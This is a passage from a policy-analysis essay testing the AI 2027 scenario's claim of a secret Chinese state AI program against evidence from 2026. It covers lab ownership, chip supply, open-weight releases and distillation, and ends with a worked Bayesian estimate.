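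Johanna Costigan took an intermediate position, arguing that officials tacitly support AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms, and that the Party is therefore unlikely to suppress it out of fear of losing control. The ChinaTalk contributor was also undecided, because Xi's stress on applications counts against any single technological goal, but his wish to plan computing power nationally is what one would expect before a push for general AI.

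Later evidence has mostly favored Loke's view. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati contrasts China's focus on spreading AI across particular industries with the billions that the United States is spending on superintelligence. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group attributes China's focus largely to American export controls, reasoning that a country short of chips does better by deploying cheap models that are nearly as good as the best. If Rhodium is right, this focus could weaken as China's chip supply improves.

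The main evidence for a secret program is a line in the 15th Five-Year Plan about exploring pathways to general AI. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes this as a deliberate hedge across several methods, including robots and brain-inspired systems. A government that spreads its research this way takes general AI seriously, but its approach is nearly the opposite of putting everything into one giant language-model project.

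Some of the disagreement goes away if the government and the laboratories want different things. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI while policymakers pursue another approach. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang Wenfeng repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that AGI remained DeepSeek's goal. The term may also refer to something less ambitious in China than in California. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term aim among several.

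Xi's speech about applications at the April 2025 Politburo session is consistent with AI 2027, because the scenario's General Secretary prefers manufacturing until mid-2026. What Xi and the government published in 2026 is a better test. Neither the Plan in March nor the speech in July made AGI a national goal, and the money went mainly to chips and adoption. If Xi changed his mind in mid-2026, as the scenario's leader does, he did so without telling the officials who read his speeches for instructions. That is possible for a secret project, but not for the scenario's very large reallocation of people and chips, because thousands of officials would have to carry it out.

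### Who owns the laboratories

The merger in the scenario would require rival companies to give up their independence. The state increased its stake in them over 2026, but their founders and commercial investors remained in charge.

DeepSeek is the most important case, because the fictional DeepCent is partly modelled on it. Until 2026, Liang's hedge fund financed DeepSeek. In June the company closed its first outside funding round, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Liang put in a controlling share himself, and the top outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*).

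State investors were prominent in a later DeepSeek funding round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* puts the round at nearly $16 billion and says that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), which appears to concern the same round, reports that registration records list the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom as members of a partnership that holds the investment. The other members include Tencent, CATL, the social media company Xiaohongshu and several venture funds.

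Graylin and colleagues call DeepSeek partially state-owned and say its valuation depends on its status as a national champion and on the expectation of state support. Such a company would find it hard to refuse a request from Beijing. But the state could already put heavy pressure on any Chinese company without owning shares in it, as the technology crackdown that began in 2020 showed. The shares give the state more information and a formal voice in the company, and they make a later takeover simpler, but they are not evidence that a takeover has happened.

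The other developers have sought money from different investors. Z.ai, which is partly state-owned, and MiniMax have listed on the stock market, and in March Triolo expected Moonshot to follow. A company preparing to sell shares has to disclose its finances and risks to investors, so it is a poor candidate for a secret merger. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments want equity in startups, and that firms with plans abroad often resist because foreign customers distrust state ownership. Firms that already belonged to one national collective would have little reason to bargain over equity stakes.

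There is no public evidence that leading developers have merged or been ordered to share weights or methods. The number of models on show at the World AI Conference fell sharply from more than 100 in 2025 to far fewer in 2026, but this could be because weaker companies drop out of any crowded market.

Chinese AI companies share a great deal voluntarily. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan gives the example of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method that reduces the computing and memory a model needs to handle long texts. DeepSeek published it and Z.ai adopted it. Chinese laboratories therefore already get, without a state order, part of what the scenario's "information-sharing mechanism" is meant to provide. This makes a merger less necessary and also harder to detect, because rival models can have similar designs without a secret arrangement.

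### Where the chips are

The AI Futures Project explains its assumptions about Chinese compute in a companion essay, *Why America Wins*. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15%, and everyone else 10%. Google alone had about as many as all of China, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. The essay then assumes that China pools two-thirds of its share, or 10% of the world total, in one national effort. To do that, the state would have to take that many chips from their current users or buy nearly all of the country's new ones for years.

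Nothing in the 2026 record resembles a secret, state-run frontier program. Alibaba has installed hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design, and the clusters built with them serve more than 400 clients, according to Charles Sun in the DigiChina collection. Chinese startups use much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai's former name) combined.

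Chinese data centers are also small by American standards. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. In the scenario, the zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant already has enough power for the world's largest cluster by mid-2026.

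An estimate of known sites can't rule out an unknown one. But Chinese companies are visibly short of chips, and many of the best ones they use belong to partners abroad, so a secret, sealed-off site in China could not easily use them. Triolo, for example, repeats an allegation that Moonshot has used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia.

The government wants more central control over computing. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina collection, describes a National Unified Computing Power Network that would pool resources and send work from many different users to underused data centers. The network would be badly suited to training a frontier model, because it moves separate jobs between distant cities, while training requires a great many chips linked closely together. Triolo expects the government to have more direct influence over chip manufacturing, where officials will work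 with Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and others to allocate advanced production. The scenario's account of Chinese compute would look much stronger if that allocation began to favor one customer with no obvious business.

For now, this is the claim that has fared worst, and open-source policy had nothing to do with it.

### What state laboratories publish

A government that wanted to hide its best AI work would presumably start with the laboratories it funds. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most capable of these, as far as outsiders can tell, and it publishes a lot. Triolo, in Graylin and colleagues, lists the InternLM family of open-weight language models, the InternVL models, which also handle images, and OpenCompass, a system for testing open and closed models that covers hundreds of benchmarks.

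The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, gave a public talk at the 2026 World AI Conference on how to test advanced models and agents throughout their development. Triolo describes the laboratory as a model developer, a government-supported research institution, a commercial operation and a potential judge of its competitors' models. In the AI 2027 scenario, a national program would surely have absorbed such a laboratory early, including its staff and its knowledge of how to train very large models.

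Its openness is better evidence than a private company's, because the government could have kept its work secret without upsetting any shareholder, but it is only one laboratory. ChinaTalk describes Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, whose director lectured to the Politburo in 2018, as associated with the military. No open-source policy requires a military-linked laboratory to publish everything. Some secret military AI research almost certainly exists in China, as it does in other large military powers, but the scenario requires a secret project that is ahead of every other in the country.

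If China had a secret state program, its public models would tend to fall behind the best it could make, but outsiders can measure only the public ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was among the strongest models in the world when its weights were released in July 2026, and Webster writes that China "apparently shares its best with everyone". He also reports that American and British government testers found recent top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive hacking, the ability a state would have most reason to keep for itself. This could mean that China lacks the ability or that developers leave it out of the models they release.

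Companies also normally keep models to themselves for a few months before releasing them. DeepSeek began hinting at V4 in January 2026 and released it in April, and USCC cites reports of internal tests in between.

### Whether theft and open release can coexist

A country could steal American AI and still give its own away, and American companies say something similar is already happening. According to USCC, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts and proxy services. The accused companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, all of which publish their models' weights.

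Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls on them, argues that distillation and the evasion of export controls have allowed them to stay close to the frontier. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that most Chinese progress comes from copying, because researchers in China publish over 40% of the world's AI papers and most laboratories distill one another's models. Anthropic and the paper disagree about how much distillation matters, but neither suggests that a company has to stop publishing to do it.

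Stealing weights, as in AI 2027, takes the model itself, whereas distillation copies only some of its behavior. A company that published a lightly altered copy of a stolen model would risk exposure, because the owner could compare the two. Whoever held the stolen model would keep it private and use it for research, while other Chinese companies could go on releasing their own work. Those releases would even help the thieves by providing an innocent explanation for rapid progress. The record on open source is therefore almost no evidence for or against this claim.

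### The argument from openness

There is a case, beyond official slogans, for treating open release as evidence against a secret program. If the winner of the AI race gains a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months is extremely valuable. A developer that publishes strong weights and a paper on how it built them gives that lead away, because American laboratories can study the methods and use them on far more chips. A government that believed what the scenario's General Secretary believes by mid-2026 should have stopped this immediately, and the Chinese government had the power to do so. Chinese companies kept publishing, so the government probably did not believe it.

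China's shortage of chips strengthens the argument against a secret frontier project. The United States could perhaps run one alongside several public projects, but China has far fewer chips. If a hidden project took two-thirds of them, public developers would be left with a third of what they had before. They should then have released fewer models, released them later, or fallen further behind American developers in quality. Instead, their models improved during 2026. Chips abroad could have made up for some of the loss, but hardly all of it.

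This is a good argument against a program of the size that AI 2027 describes, but a much weaker one against a smaller program.

A developer can publish one generation of models while keeping the next private. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every four months and releases each one only when its successor is ready. The public would see a steady supply of excellent open models, but the laboratory would always be four months ahead of them. Today that is a modest advantage. But in August 2027 of the scenario, AI makes Chinese research ten times faster, so the same release schedule could hide a lead worth 40 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

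The absence of a secret program from public documents is also weak evidence that none exists. China's plans and speeches would not mention such a program even if there were one, and officials would have good reason to keep the existing language on open source, because removing it would attract attention.

Policy could change quickly too. MOFCOM met with AI companies in June 2026 and published a licensing draft in October, and an informal instruction to a few companies would take less time. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines how a change might happen, in a story where Z.ai releases an open model of alarming ability and Chinese officials are torn between their ambitions for AI and security at home. The record of open releases up to December 2026 is evidence only of what the leadership wanted until then.

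Openness may also be a strategy for a country that is behind. Free models reduce the profits American companies can expect, and perhaps investment in American data centers. If national power comes to depend on combining AI with industry, spreading AI everywhere helps the country with the most factories. Both reasons would be weaker if Chinese laboratories took the lead, because they would then be giving away their own advantage. China's past openness is therefore a poor guide to what it would do if it were ahead.

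### Critics and authors on the scenario's China

Critics of AI 2027 say it poorly explains why China's General Secretary changes his mind. In the scenario, he nationalizes AI research partly because China is falling behind in algorithms. But the actual gap between good Chinese and American labs was small when the scenario was published, and officials would have had difficulty seeing it. The critics also object that the scenario doesn't explain why China publishes models now.

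The AI Futures Project's main published argument is about chips. It argues that "AI prowess depends on the amount of compute concentrated in a single project," so a country with a fifth of America's compute can stay close only by pooling what it has. Its essay lists rapid Chinese centralization and weak American enforcement of chip controls among its "conservative assumptions", meaning assumptions favorable to China. According to the essay, America's lead grows if China does not centralize.

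This reply changes what the evidence from 2026 shows. Kokotajlo and colleagues state a goal of "predictive accuracy", which suggests that they meant the merger as a forecast. In the companion essay, it works more like a concession to readers who thought the scenario underrated China. If the merger never happens, the forecast is wrong, but their broader conclusion that America stays ahead is stronger. That alone would not refute their account of how AI develops.

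The essay also contains an argument against the sealed zone, which is that if a country isolates its researchers on a secure military base and bans their phones, "many of them will quit" and progress will slow. Chinese researchers may be less free to leave than American ones, but DeepSeek has treated the respect of other engineers as a way to attract staff, and a secret compound would remove that attraction.

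A more modest form of nationalization would avoid some of these problems. The state could let companies use one another's unreleased models and methods while each kept its name, staff and customers. This would fit the first stage of AI 2027's scenario, in which companies only share ideas, and foreigners would have trouble telling it apart from today's voluntary sharing. This version arguably remains possible, but it would not concentrate the chips, and AI 2027's argument depends on that concentration.

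The scenario's predictions may be early rather than wrong, so a missed date in 2026 would not by itself refute them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If political events slipped in proportion, the leader's conversion would move from mid-2026 to about March 2027, and the sharing of weights from the end of 2026 to about December 2027. However, there is no strong reason to think that a leader's decisions follow the pace of test scores, and technical progress has sped up since the period the paper graded.

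### How far the record should move an estimate

How strongly the open-source record counts for or against a secret program depends on how likely that record would be if the program existed, compared with how likely it would be if it didn't. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that before looking at open-source policy, an analyst gives a 10% chance that China has a secret, state-run frontier program. (Users of a small prediction market, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, at one point gave a 9% chance that the Party would nationalize AI research, which is a related but different question.) If the program exists, the analyst sees a 60% chance of a record of open release like China's, because the state might keep publishing as cover or for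 its other benefits. If there is no program, the chance is 90% rather than 100%, because companies might have closed their models anyway to make money or avoid misuse.

P(program given record) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.87 ≈ 0.07

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary Chinas. A hundred of them have the secret program, and 60 of those also have the open-source record. Of the 900 without the program, 810 have the record. In total, 870 Chinas have the record, and 60 of those, or about 7%, have the secret program.

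So the record lowers the estimate from 10% to 7%. The result depends mainly on the 60% figure. For a program as large as the one in AI 2027, which would take chips away from public developers, an analyst might use 20% instead, and the estimate would fall to about 2%. For a small program that left the companies alone, 85% might be more reasonable, and the estimate would fall only to about 9.5%. People who disagree about what open source proves may have programs of different sizes in mind.

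Seven Chinese documents that praise open source are together only slightly stronger evidence than one, because they largely repeat one another, and officials who wanted to keep up appearances would have repeated the praise in all seven. An analyst who applied the 60% and 90% to each document separately would count much the same evidence seven times and arrive at a misleadingly low probability of about 0.6%.

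Other observations would be more informative. The table starts from the 7% estimate and adds one new observation at a time. The likelihoods are again invented.

| New observation | Chance of seeing it if the program exists | Chance if it does not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another speech by Xi in favor of open source | 85% | 90% | about 7% |
| Rival developers still raise money separately and publish near-best models through 2027 | 30% | 80% | about 3% |
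| A reliable count finds nearly all of China's AI chips in ordinary commercial use | 10% | 70% | about 1% |
| Several developers withhold their best models with no commercial explanation | 50% | 15% | about 20% |
| Leading researchers from rival companies stop publishing and move to the same place | 40% | 4% | about 43% |
| A two-gigawatt data center appears with heavy security and no known customers | 50% | 2% | about 65% |

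The speech barely matters because Xi would probably give it whether or not a secret program existed. The data center matters most because a secret program would need one and hardly anybody else would build it. An analyst could change these percentages a good deal without changing that order.

Withheld models are weaker evidence of a secret state program than the disappearance of well-known researchers would be, because companies have many ordinary reasons to keep a model private. Alibaba and Baidu already do so, and under the October draft a developer might also delay a release over licensing. Researchers' names appear on papers and in company announcements, and if a few dozen of the best-known ones disappeared from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba within a few months, it would be hard to explain as a business decision.
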